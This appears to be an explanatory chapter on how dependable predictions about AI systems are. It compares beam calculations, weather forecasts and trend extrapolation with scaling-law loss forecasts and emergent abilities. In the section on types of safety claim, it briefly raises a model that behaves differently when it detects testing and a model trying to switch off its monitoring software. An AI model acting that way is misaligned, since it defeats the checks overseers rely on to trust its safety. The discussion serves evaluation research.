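# What Would Make Claims About AI Behavior as Dependable as Engineering Calculations

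## What makes a prediction dependable: beams, weather and trends

A company that releases an AI system makes predictions about it, for example that it will answer most questions correctly, that it cannot help someone build a weapon, or that it will rarely reveal private data. When a developer justifies training or releasing a system by saying that it will not, cannot or will only rarely do something, that statement is a safety claim. A safety claim is no more dependable than the prediction behind it, and people make predictions about AI in very different ways.

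An engineering-style calculation derives its result from known mechanisms or first principles, with a known error and known limits of use. A weather-style forecast gives a probability based on a partly understood model fitted to current data, and forecasters check it against what happens. A trend extrapolation extends a fitted curve beyond the data without explaining why the curve holds.

### Networks, training and loss

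A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through a long chain of simple steps. At each step, it multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Large networks have billions of weights or more, and training sets them. The weights start out random. The training program runs the network on some examples and computes the loss, which is the network's average error on them. It then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes all these changes at once and moves on to the next examples. Before training, people choose the learning rate, which controls the size of these changes. Settings that people choose, rather than the network learning them, are called hyperparameters.

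A language model is a neural network trained on text. Its input is a passage cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and its output is a probability for every token that could come next. The loss for one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half, 2.3 if it was one tenth, and zero if it was one. To produce text, the program draws a token according to the probabilities, appends it and repeats. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers, so we can ask how probable a bad answer is. Developers usually train the model further on example answers and human ratings so that it follows instructions. Users care about downstream tasks such as arithmetic or coding, and a low loss on text does not by itself show how well a model does them.

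A physicist's equations approximate a material thing, but a neural network consists entirely of mathematics. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) concludes from this that exact analysis is possible in principle, and that the obstacle is how hard the system is to understand. In practice, researchers mostly run experiments to see what happens. The regularities they have found tend to hold only in closely related settings, whereas the law of gravity applies both to objects on the ground and to the Moon in its orbit.

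### Calculating the sag of a beam

Take a steel beam that rests on two supports 4 metres apart and carries a load of 10 kilonewtons, about the weight of a tonne, at its midpoint. The midpoint sags by

PL³ / (48EI)

where P is the load, L the span, E the stiffness of the material (Young's modulus) and I a number that depends only on the shape of the cross-section. The formula follows from mechanics. At every point the beam's curvature equals the bending moment there divided by EI, and the moment rises evenly from zero at each support to PL/4 in the middle. Adding up the curvature twice along the beam, with no sag at the supports, yields the formula. With E = 200 GPa and I = 8 × 10⁻⁶ m⁴, the sag is 10,000 × 64 / (48 × 200 × 10⁹ × 8 × 10⁻⁶) = 0.0083 metres, or 8.3 millimetres. Doubling the span would multiply it by eight.

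Engineers also know when the formula applies. The beam must start out straight and be slender, with a length more than ten times its height. The sag must be small compared with the span, and the steel must spring back when the load comes off. Within those limits, the result should be within about 5% of the true sag. A standard I-beam of this stiffness is roughly 16 centimetres tall, and the load stresses it to about 100 MPa, well under half the stress at which ordinary structural steel starts to deform permanently. The example is therefore well within the formula's domain of validity, the range of conditions in which it is known to work.

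The constants and their scatter both come from measurement. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety collects such figures for engineers. Its *Probabilistic Model Code, Part 3, Resistance Models* gives a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation as a share of the mean) of 3% for the stiffness of structural steel and 7% for its yield strength. For the beam above, 3% is a quarter of a millimetre. The committee limits these figures to static loads and to grades with a specified yield strength of up to 380 MPa, and says they should not be applied to ultra-high-strength steels without checking.

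Building codes often limit a beam's sag to 1/400 or 1/600 of its span, which is 10 or 6.7 millimetres here, so this beam would pass the looser limit and fail the stricter one. Designers also leave a margin by using safety factors, which means calculating with heavier loads and weaker steel than they expect. JCSS's *Target Reliability* proposes a target collapse rate of about one in 100,000 per year for the most common design situation, and stricter targets for elements likely to collapse without warning.

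None of this is a guarantee, because the committee's target rates leave out human error and ignorance, which do bring structures down. In March 2018 a pedestrian bridge under construction at Florida International University fell onto a Miami road and killed six people. *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street, Miami, Florida*, a report by the NTSB, which investigates US transport accidents, found that the designers had miscalculated both the load on a joint and its capacity. Construction Dive, a trade news site, reported that the load was almost double the designers' figure. An outside review missed the errors, and the engineer in charge did not understand what the cracks in the joint meant. The structural theory was sound enough for investigators to use it to find the mistake.

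Investigations of failures also change engineering practice. After the Silver Bridge between West Virginia and Ohio collapsed in 1967 and killed 46 people, the inquiry led to national inspection standards, as the US highway agency FHWA recounts. Inspectors must now check most American bridges every 24 months, according to the trade magazine ENR. Even so, JCSS describes the probabilities structural engineers use as degrees of belief and, at best, "best estimates" of real frequencies, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, a talk on safety regulation, Strigini (2025) says that expensive analyses that find accidents improbable enough to permit operation are often wrong.

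### Forecasting the weather

Weather forecasters have equations too, for the motion, heat and moisture of the air, but they cannot solve them the way an engineer solves the equations for a beam. A computer model divides the atmosphere into a grid. Modellers have to approximate clouds and turbulence smaller than a grid cell, and they tune these approximations until the results look right. The starting conditions are also uncertain, because measurements do not cover the whole atmosphere.

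Data assimilation sets a weather forecast's starting point by correcting the model's own short forecast for the present hour with new readings from satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations. It gives less weight to sources that usually have larger errors. Small errors remain and grow, so forecasters run an ensemble of many forecasts from slightly different starting states. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs 50 such variants beside its main forecast. If rain falls over a town in 15 of the 50, the raw estimate is 30%, which forecasters adjust where past forecasts have shown a bias. Forecasters can tell that a forecast is weak when the variants diverge early.

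The daily check matters most. Forecasters can compare every forecast with the actual weather within days, and weather services publish the scores. A common one is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet found in a 2015 *Nature* review that skill at three to ten days ahead had grown by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast was as good as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. Since 2025 the European centre has also run a model that learned from past weather data instead of solving the physical equations. Forecasters can judge it by the same scores without knowing how it works inside.

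Comparing forecasts with outcomes can't establish that kind of trust for very rare events. A hundred days with a 30% forecast are enough to reveal a serious bias, but no archive of daily weather is long enough to check a stated chance of one in a million.

### Extending a trend

Someone who extends a curve lacks the engineer's knowledge of the mechanism and usually lacks the forecaster's thousands of scored attempts. For example, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli used measurements from an earlier experiment in which programmers removed bugs from a program one at a time and recorded how often it failed at each stage. They fitted an exponential decline to the six points and extended it to estimate when the program would be reliable enough for an aircraft.

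A power law, in which the failure probability falls as a fixed power of the stage number, fits the same six points somewhat better (a correlation of −0.97 on logarithmic scales, compared with −0.91 for the other curve). The table compares the two curves.

| Stage of debugging | Measured chance of failure per input | Exponential curve | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.0012 | 0.0011 | 0.0010 |
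| 6 | 0.00077 | 0.00026 | 0.00047 |
| 7 | no data | 0.00006 | 0.00024 |
| 24 | no data | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The curves differ by a factor of four one stage past the data, and by a factor of more than half a billion at stage 24. The exponential curve reaches the aircraft standard at that stage, while the power law takes about 2,600 stages. We can't tell from the six measurements which curve is right. To choose between them, we would need either a reason to expect failures to decline in one of these ways or data from much later stages, which the extrapolation was meant to replace.

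Trends can still be useful. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a language model's loss to its size, data and computation, have held over many orders of magnitude. But a long record of success is evidence about the range it covers, and Butler and Finelli saw little reason to expect a reliability model that is accurate at moderate levels to stay accurate at extreme ones.

### Five questions about any prediction

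The beam, the forecast and the bug curve differ on points that one can check for any prediction about AI.

1. What quantity does it concern? An average score and a worst case are different things, and success with one need not carry over to the other.
2. Did someone state it in advance? Any flexible curve can fit results that are already in.
3. How large was the error? The beam formula comes with a figure of 5%, and weather services publish their scores.
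4. Where does the method stop working? For the beam there is a list of conditions. For the bug curve there is none.
5. Does it warn before it fails? An overloaded steel beam usually bends visibly before it breaks, and an ensemble spreads out. A fitted curve looks just as smooth past the point where it has gone wrong.

The fifth question is easy to neglect. If a method gives warning before it fails, people have time to stop using it. For the same reason, JCSS asks for more reliability where a collapse would be sudden.

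### Four types of safety claim

How good a prediction has to be depends on what someone wants to claim with it.

| Type of claim | What it asserts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Average claim | An average will lie in a stated range | The model will solve 80 to 85% of the problems in a coding test |
| Inability claim | The system cannot do X | The model cannot guide a novice through making a nerve agent |
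| Rarity claim | Failures under stated conditions are rarer than p | In customer service, fewer than one conversation in a million reveals private data |
| Never claim | The system never does X, under any input or when unobserved | The model never tries to switch off the software that monitors it |

Claims about average performance are the easiest to test, since a thousand questions are enough to estimate a success rate to within about three percentage points. But they don't identify the conditions in which a system fails. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems that all have an average performance of 62.5%. One does badly mainly on winding roads, another mainly in fog, and two fail in no simple pattern. The average is therefore little help to a passenger about to set off into foggy mountains.

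An inability claim requires testers to try hard to make the system do the thing, because a failed attempt may only mean that they were not skilful enough. A never claim is even harder to support, because a language model has too many possible inputs to try them all. The words "when unobserved" add another difficulty because, unlike a beam, a model may be able to tell that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and may behave differently when it is not. Rarity claims look more manageable, since testers can at least count failures.

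### How far testing can go

Suppose testers run a system n times and see no failures. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence, which is exactly 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this formula for small medical trials. For n above 30, the result is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to fellow surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero.

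A thousand trials without a failure support an upper bound of three in a thousand on the failure rate. To support a bound of one in a million, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4.7 million in total. Even that bound may be too loose for a widely used product, because a system that gives a billion answers a day could meet it and still fail a thousand times a day.

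Butler and Finelli considered an aircraft flight-control system with an allowed failure probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. Seeing a single failure would take about 10¹⁰ hours of testing, which is more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

Language models are much quicker to test, and a well-funded developer can afford three million queries. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) noted that, after two decades of cheaper computing, simulation had made very long tests feasible, and the limiting question had become whether the test set-up and the grading of results could be trusted. An automatic grader checking three million language model answers can make the failure count too low if it misses one bad answer in a hundred thousand. The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and match the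 conditions of real use. When users send inputs unlike the test inputs, a difference known as distribution shift, the bound no longer applies.

Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards gives a dependable estimate only if they fail independently, which is hard to test. Butler and Finelli considered three separately written programs that vote on each output. If each fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in 10¹⁰ hours. But suppose the programs share a weakness and fail together once in 10⁷ hours. That rate is about 300 times higher, yet a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure in either case. An experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, suggests that shared weaknesses are normal. It ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and joint failures were far more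 common than independence would predict.

If tests alone cannot support an extreme claim, the remaining confidence has to come from what one knew before testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain this using Bayesian probability, which treats a probability as a degree of belief that evidence updates. Someone with no prior knowledge who sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failure should give even odds that it lasts another 1,000. To conclude from the same test that it has even odds of lasting a million hours, one would have to believe nearly that much before the test. A developer's good record helps only modestly. After ten successes in ten projects and no other information, the chance that the eleventh also succeeds is 11/12.

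Engineers in older fields often have good reason for a strong prior belief that a design will work. Littlewood and Strigini list three reasons: a well-understood theory, designs that change little from one generation to the next, and the habit of building for more stress than the structure will meet. That habit works because a beam responds smoothly to load, so one that holds 20 kilonewtons will also hold 10. They point out that the same inference can't be made about software, because it fails on particular, unobvious combinations of events and often has no identifiable quantity equivalent to load.

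## Predicting a model's training loss before it is trained

Unlike software failures, a language model's loss is an average over many tokens, so it falls smoothly as developers add weights, data and computation. Developers can therefore train a series of small models, fit a curve to their losses and estimate a much larger model's loss before training it.

### The formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed the formula that most researchers now use. They trained more than 400 language models on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion weights, which researchers also call parameters. The formula for the final loss is

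loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants that the researchers chose to fit their measurements.

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. It is above zero because text is never fully predictable. For example, many words could follow "She opened the". A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, which limits how closely a network can match the best possible predictor. B/D^β is the extra loss from stopping after a finite number of tokens. A and B set the size of these two terms, and α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

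The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the calculation is:

- parameter penalty: 406.4 / (70 × 10⁹)^0.34 = 406.4 / 4,868 = 0.083
- data penalty: 410.7 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 410.7 / 2,517 = 0.163
- loss: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

At a loss of 1.94, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about one in seven.

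The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between parameters and training tokens. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, because each token requires about two operations per parameter to run the network, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to change the weights. If the total is fixed, using more parameters means training on fewer tokens. The loss is lowest where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, because there a 1% increase in parameters would reduce the loss as much as a 1% increase in tokens. The best N therefore grows as the computation raised to the power β/(α+β), and the best D as the computation raised to the power α/(α+β). With the published constants these powers are 0.45 and 0.55, so parameters and data should grow at nearly the same rate. Ten times the computation, divided in the best way, removes only about 30% of the loss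 above E.

### Two groups, opposite advice

Two years earlier, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), a group working mostly at OpenAI, had trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* reported that loss fell as a power law in model size, data and computation, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. It concluded that developers should spend most of any extra computation on larger models. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this meant that a developer with ten times the computation should make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Based on their own results, they recommended multiplying both by about 3.2.

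Developers had followed the earlier advice. OpenAI trained GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and DeepMind trained Gopher (280 billion) on 300 billion tokens each. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, including a data penalty of 0.25 and a parameter penalty of only 0.05. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that a model a quarter of Gopher's size, trained on over four times as many tokens with about the same compute, would do better. They trained that model, Chinchilla, which is the one used in the worked example above.

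Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on all 19 collections in a standard test set, and scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. This was a real test because the researchers committed to an expensive run before they knew the result. However, Chinchilla also used a newer optimizer (the procedure that turns the calculated directions into weight changes) and stored its weights more precisely during training. Both changes helped in a smaller trial, so they may account for some of the improvement. The group also had only two comparable runs at that scale.

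Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which developers usually lower gradually during a run. Kaplan's group had used the same learning-rate schedule for every model. To see what a model would reach with fewer tokens, they read its loss partway through a longer run, before the learning rate had come down. A run planned for that shorter length would have reached a lower loss. Kaplan's group had checked whether the schedule mattered and found that it hardly did, but they had tested this on models trained until they stopped improving, and their advice was for models stopped well before that point.

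Porian and colleagues (2024) traced the conflict to several choices that matter most in small models: how to count parameters, how long to spend raising the learning rate at the start of training, and whether to tune the settings separately for each model size. Kaplan's group left the embedding, a table that turns each token into a list of numbers, out of its parameter counts. One of its small models, with two layers and a width of 128, has about 390,000 parameters without the table and 6.8 million with it, which is 17 times as many. For one of its largest models, the table adds only about 5%. Because the table changes the count so much more for small models, leaving it out changes the slope of a line fitted across model sizes.

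The disagreement came from how each group had produced its data points. Both curves fitted those points well, so neither group could have found the problem by checking its own fit.

The Chinchilla work led to a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this ratio gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. Developers now often train small models on far more tokens because small models are cheaper to run afterwards.

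### What was wrong with the published constants

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation Epoch AI tried to reproduce the constants. They did not have the original measurements, so they recovered data for 240 of the training runs from the positions and colors of the points in a published graph. Their best fit to these points was E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

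Two mistakes explained most of the difference. The published paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program, which adjusts the constants step by step until the error stops improving, had also stopped before it reached the best fit, because Hoffmann's group had made the numbers too small by averaging the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. A lead author of the original paper confirmed this.

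Stopping early also made the result look far too certain. The original paper gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent relating the best model size to compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues had probably done fewer than 500. The faulty constants also implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla was trained at 20. The advice to use about 20 still held because Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the best ratio in two other ways, which agreed with each other, and the corrected fit also gives about 20.

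The table applies both sets of constants to Gopher, to Chinchilla and to an imaginary model far beyond the data.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, published constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Imaginary | 10 trillion | 200 trillion | 1.75 | 1.84 |

The two versions give nearly the same loss for Gopher, but their predictions differ more as the model and its data grow. With unlimited size and data, they would differ by 0.13, the difference between the two values of E.

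Even the corrected constants are imprecise. The standard error of B is 1,293, or 62% of its value, while the stiffness of structural steel has a scatter of 3%. The constants can vary this much and still fit because a change in one can make up for a change in another. They also aren't properties of language the way stiffness is a property of steel. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the values of their own constants depended on how they had split text into tokens and had no fundamental meaning.

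### GPT-4's loss, predicted from much smaller runs

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known forecast of this kind. The company wanted to know the final loss of GPT-4, then its largest model, on a collection of its own computer code that was not in the training data. It trained smaller models by the same method, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and fitted the curve

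loss = aC^b + c

where C is the computation, b is negative and c plays the same part as E. One variable is enough if developers divide each budget between parameters and data in a consistent way. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the main run began, without using any of its partial results. The final loss landed on the curve.

This extrapolation over four orders of magnitude worked partly because OpenAI had put much of the project's effort into training methods that behave the same way at every scale. The company did this because tuning the settings of such a large run by trial and error is impractical. Engineers in older fields do something similar when they keep a new design close to earlier ones.

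The case is limited evidence about the method in general. OpenAI published a graph and reported "high accuracy", but gave no percentage error. It withheld the model's size, its data and the amount of computation, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation. It also published the forecast after it knew the outcome, and a company has less reason to publish a forecast that turned out wrong.

### How small the test models can be

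If researchers could fit the curve to very small models, many more of them could afford to make and check such forecasts. Most researchers had concluded that models below about 100 million parameters were too erratic. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of hyperparameters was the main cause.

The group, at Meta and New York University, fitted the formula to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, used models of 67 to 134 million to check their choices, and kept those of 268 million for the final test. At each size they drew random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the number of examples between weight changes, and kept the best results. With 4 combinations per size, no law was visible. With 16, the points were still too scattered for a reliable fit. With 64, the law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it predicted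 the loss of the larger models accurately.

Small models need so many attempts because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Loss in bits per character does not depend on how the text is split into tokens. Four random draws therefore have about a 28% chance of including a good combination at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger. A researcher who tries only a few settings will make the smallest models look worse than they are, by an amount that varies with size, and then fit a curve to those skewed losses.

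Once the search was thorough, other choices mattered less. Six ways of counting parameters all gave a reasonable law. This does not contradict Porian and colleagues, who were explaining a disagreement about how best to divide a budget, whereas Lourie and colleagues measured how well the curve predicted loss. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training still mattered, cutting the squared error on the test models by 98%.

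The accurate prediction covered a factor of eight in model size. To test predictions at larger sizes, the group drew separate samples of 128 runs at each of the four smallest sizes and fitted a curve to each sample. The curves agreed near the data but spread apart beyond it, mostly because the estimates of E varied widely. Small models have losses far above the floor that E describes, so those losses provide little information about its value.

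This uncertainty can reverse a conclusion. The group compared two designs that differ in where the network rescales its internal numbers. Their fits predicted that the design that was worse at every tested size would eventually overtake the other if each had its own E, but not if they shared one. The group settled the question using the results in the range they had measured and how hard each design was to tune, and advised against choosing a model solely because it has the lowest extrapolated loss.

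### Where the curve might break

A scaling law describes one way of making models. Lourie and colleagues used one source of text, one way of cutting it into tokens, one family of network designs and one training procedure. If a developer changes any of these, the constants can change, and a better procedure may reach the same loss with less computation. Some features do carry over, since Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their work on two other collections, one of web text and one of code, and reached nearly the same advice on how to divide a budget. But they trained on less than one pass through their data, so their fit gives no direct evidence about what happens when a developer runs out of new text and must repeat the old.

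Hoffmann and colleagues had a reason for including three terms in the formula, which represent the loss of a perfect predictor, a penalty for limited size and a penalty for limited training. But they did not derive the exponents. Theory for much simpler cases suggested values around 0.5, while the fit gave 0.34 and 0.28. In the beam formula, by contrast, the rule that sag grows as the cube of the span is derived from mechanics. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reports that no current theory reliably predicts the exponents from the data and the network's design. So nobody can say what must be true for the curve to continue, or check whether it will still be true at the next scale.

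Kaplan and colleagues noticed that two of their own laws would eventually contradict each other, so at least one had to fail. If data increased as slowly as they advised, their law for computation eventually predicted losses below what their law for data allowed. They expected a breakdown at or before about a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. That estimate assumed their advice about data, which Hoffmann and colleagues later overturned. Hoffmann's group also fitted separate lines to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their own best results. The slopes differed, so the true relationship bends slightly where the formula assumes a straight line.

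Even if the formula is exactly right, the measurements may not be enough to determine its predictions. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four sets of training runs from earlier studies, including the points that Epoch AI had recovered. They fitted the formula in the usual way and then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well. At 300 times the largest computation in the data, the lowest and highest estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the data set. Some of the spread arose because the fitting program failed to find the best constants, but better fitting does not always remove it. In an artificial example, two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed by a factor of 75. The factors are so large partly because the curve is nearly flat at that scale, so a small difference in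 loss corresponds to a large difference in computation.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped prepare for governments, says that scaling laws have held over six orders of magnitude of model size, which suggests that they reflect something fundamental about how networks learn. But it also calls them "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees" and warns that they may fail beyond the amounts of computation and data that developers have tried.

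### The five questions

A loss forecast extrapolates a trend, as Butler and Finelli's bug curve does, but with far more support. Researchers have measured hundreds of models, and several groups have predicted the loss of larger ones and then trained them. At least two of these predictions, for Chinchilla and GPT-4, came before the outcome. Errors are small near the data. In the examples above, even the faulty Chinchilla constants give losses within 2% of those from the corrected constants at the sizes people had trained.

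The method's limits are less clear. Nobody has a list of conditions like the one for the beam, only the range that the runs covered and the recipe they shared. A single fitted curve gives no warning of where its predictions become unreliable. Researchers can get a partial warning by plotting every curve that fits about equally well, as Mlodozeniec and Frei did. Like the forecasts in a weather ensemble, the curves spread apart where the data no longer determine the prediction. But they all come from the same formula, so they cannot show when the formula itself stops working.

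The most important limit for safety is that the forecast covers only average loss. Suppose that on one token in a million a model does something so unexpected that its loss there rises from 2 to 12, which raises the average by 0.00001. The standard error of E in the corrected Chinchilla fit is 0.03, or 3,000 times larger, so a forecast could be excellent and still give no information about this behavior.

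A model's loss can also fail to predict common behaviors. Hoffmann and colleagues generated 25,000 passages from Chinchilla and compared their automatic toxicity scores with those for Gopher. Chinchilla was clearly better at predicting text, but the average scores were almost the same, at 0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher. Kaplan and colleagues had warned in 2020 that a smooth fall in loss might hide sudden changes in what models can do. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss very accurately but still described certain capabilities as "hard to predict".

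## Predicting when a new skill will appear

In 2022 two groups of researchers described skills that small language models lacked and larger ones had. Nothing in the small models' scores indicated that these skills, which researchers call emergent capabilities, would appear. If dangerous skills appear in the same way, a developer cannot conclude from a current model's low scores that the next model will be harmless.

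### The addition curve

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives a clear example of a skill that appeared abruptly as models grew. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 in several sizes and asked each version to add pairs of three-digit numbers. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Someone who had seen only the small versions' results would have predicted that the larger versions would also score close to zero.

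Loss falls smoothly across the same range of model sizes. Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic saw no contradiction, because any single task is a tiny part of what a language model predicts. They compared this to weather forecasting, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of examples of skills that appear in larger models but not in smaller ones. Typically, scores stay at the level of random guessing up to some amount of training computation and then climb well above it. The threshold for a given skill can vary between models. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3's scores began to rise at about 2 × 10²² training operations and those of Google's LaMDA at about 10²³. Better training data might also lower the threshold.

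Results on the Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, show how a judgement that models lack a skill can go wrong. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one worked example. Its developers suggested that the design or the training objective might be the reason, and proposed training a model of similar size with a different design. Google's PaLM later did better than chance with the same general design as GPT-3 and about eight times as much computation.

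### How all-or-nothing scoring can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues instead that many of the jumps in ability come from the way researchers score the answers.

Suppose the correct answer to a question is ten tokens long, and the scorer gives credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

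| Loss per token | Chance that one token is right | Expected wrong tokens out of ten | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.36 | 0.7 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.11 | 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

The loss and the number of wrong tokens fall steadily, while the share of fully correct answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. A short test makes the change look even more sudden. If a model's true success rate is 0.1%, it will get no answers right on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten.

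The same arithmetic could explain GPT-3's addition curve. If we treat every sum as three independent digits, success rates of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to per-digit accuracies of 22%, 43% and 93%. The models may have been getting better at individual digits all along.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested their explanation on GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. They kept the models' answers but counted how many tokens in each answer were wrong, instead of requiring the whole answer to be correct, and the jumps in score became smooth improvement. When they asked many more questions, even the small models beat chance on the original all-or-nothing score.

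They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from which many of the 2022 examples came. Over 92% of the emergent abilities reported there appeared under two scoring methods. One requires the output to match the target exactly. The other gives full marks on a multiple-choice question if the right option has the highest probability, and no marks otherwise. They also deliberately produced a jump in image-recognition networks whose accuracy rose gradually with size, by giving credit only for classifying several images correctly in a row.

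### Users often need the whole answer

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo claimed only that some reported emergent abilities came from the analysis, not that language models cannot have them. How researchers score an answer doesn't change how useful it is. A program may not run if one token is wrong, and instructions for making a poison may fail if one step is wrong. For someone who needs all ten tokens to be correct, the rise from 3% to 35% is a real improvement.

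A forecaster can still use a smooth score by extending the trend in per-token accuracy and then calculating how often whole answers will be right. But the calculation depends on how errors cluster, and the Stanford group acknowledged that tokens are not independent. Wei and colleagues had already found that loss on the correct answers improved in six BIG-Bench tasks while the usual scores stayed near chance, but they could not use this to predict when the scores would rise sharply.

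They had also pointed out that a lack of partial credit is at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps appear on classification tasks too, where the answer is a single choice. The Stanford group found that some of these jumps, those of LaMDA on multiple-choice tasks, disappeared under the Brier score, a continuous measure that weather services use. However, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites evidence of emergence under continuous scores too. As late as October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* described the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

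### From a smooth loss to an erratic test score

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) investigated why scores on multiple-choice tests are so hard to predict, even though the model only has to pick an option. They tested five families of models on twelve tests and measured, for each question, how closely each stage of the scoring tracked the amount of computation used in training. The results for each stage on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, follow.

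1. The model gives the right answer a probability among all possible continuations of the text. The logarithm of this probability is the smooth quantity that scaling laws describe. For about 90% of questions, its correlation with computation was above 0.75.
2. The scorer discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. Only about 40% of questions still had such a high correlation.
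3. The scorer takes the option with the highest probability and marks it right or wrong. The correlation fell further.

The second and third stages depend on the probabilities the model gives the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. It chooses correctly if the other three get 0.2 each, but wrongly if one of them gets 0.6. A forecaster who knows only the 0.4 can't tell whether the model will choose correctly.

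Larger models tend to give more probability to both the right and wrong answers, perhaps because both are plausible text. If a tempting wrong answer gains probability faster than the right one, the model's loss on the right answer can improve while its score gets worse. Testing many questions doesn't cancel out these shifts, because each matters only if it changes which option comes first. The Brier score also depends on the wrong options, so it doesn't solve the problem, which limits the 2023 advice to use continuous scores. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that, for a given probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. They suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question, but they did not show that anyone can do this accurately.

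### How often a simple trend holds

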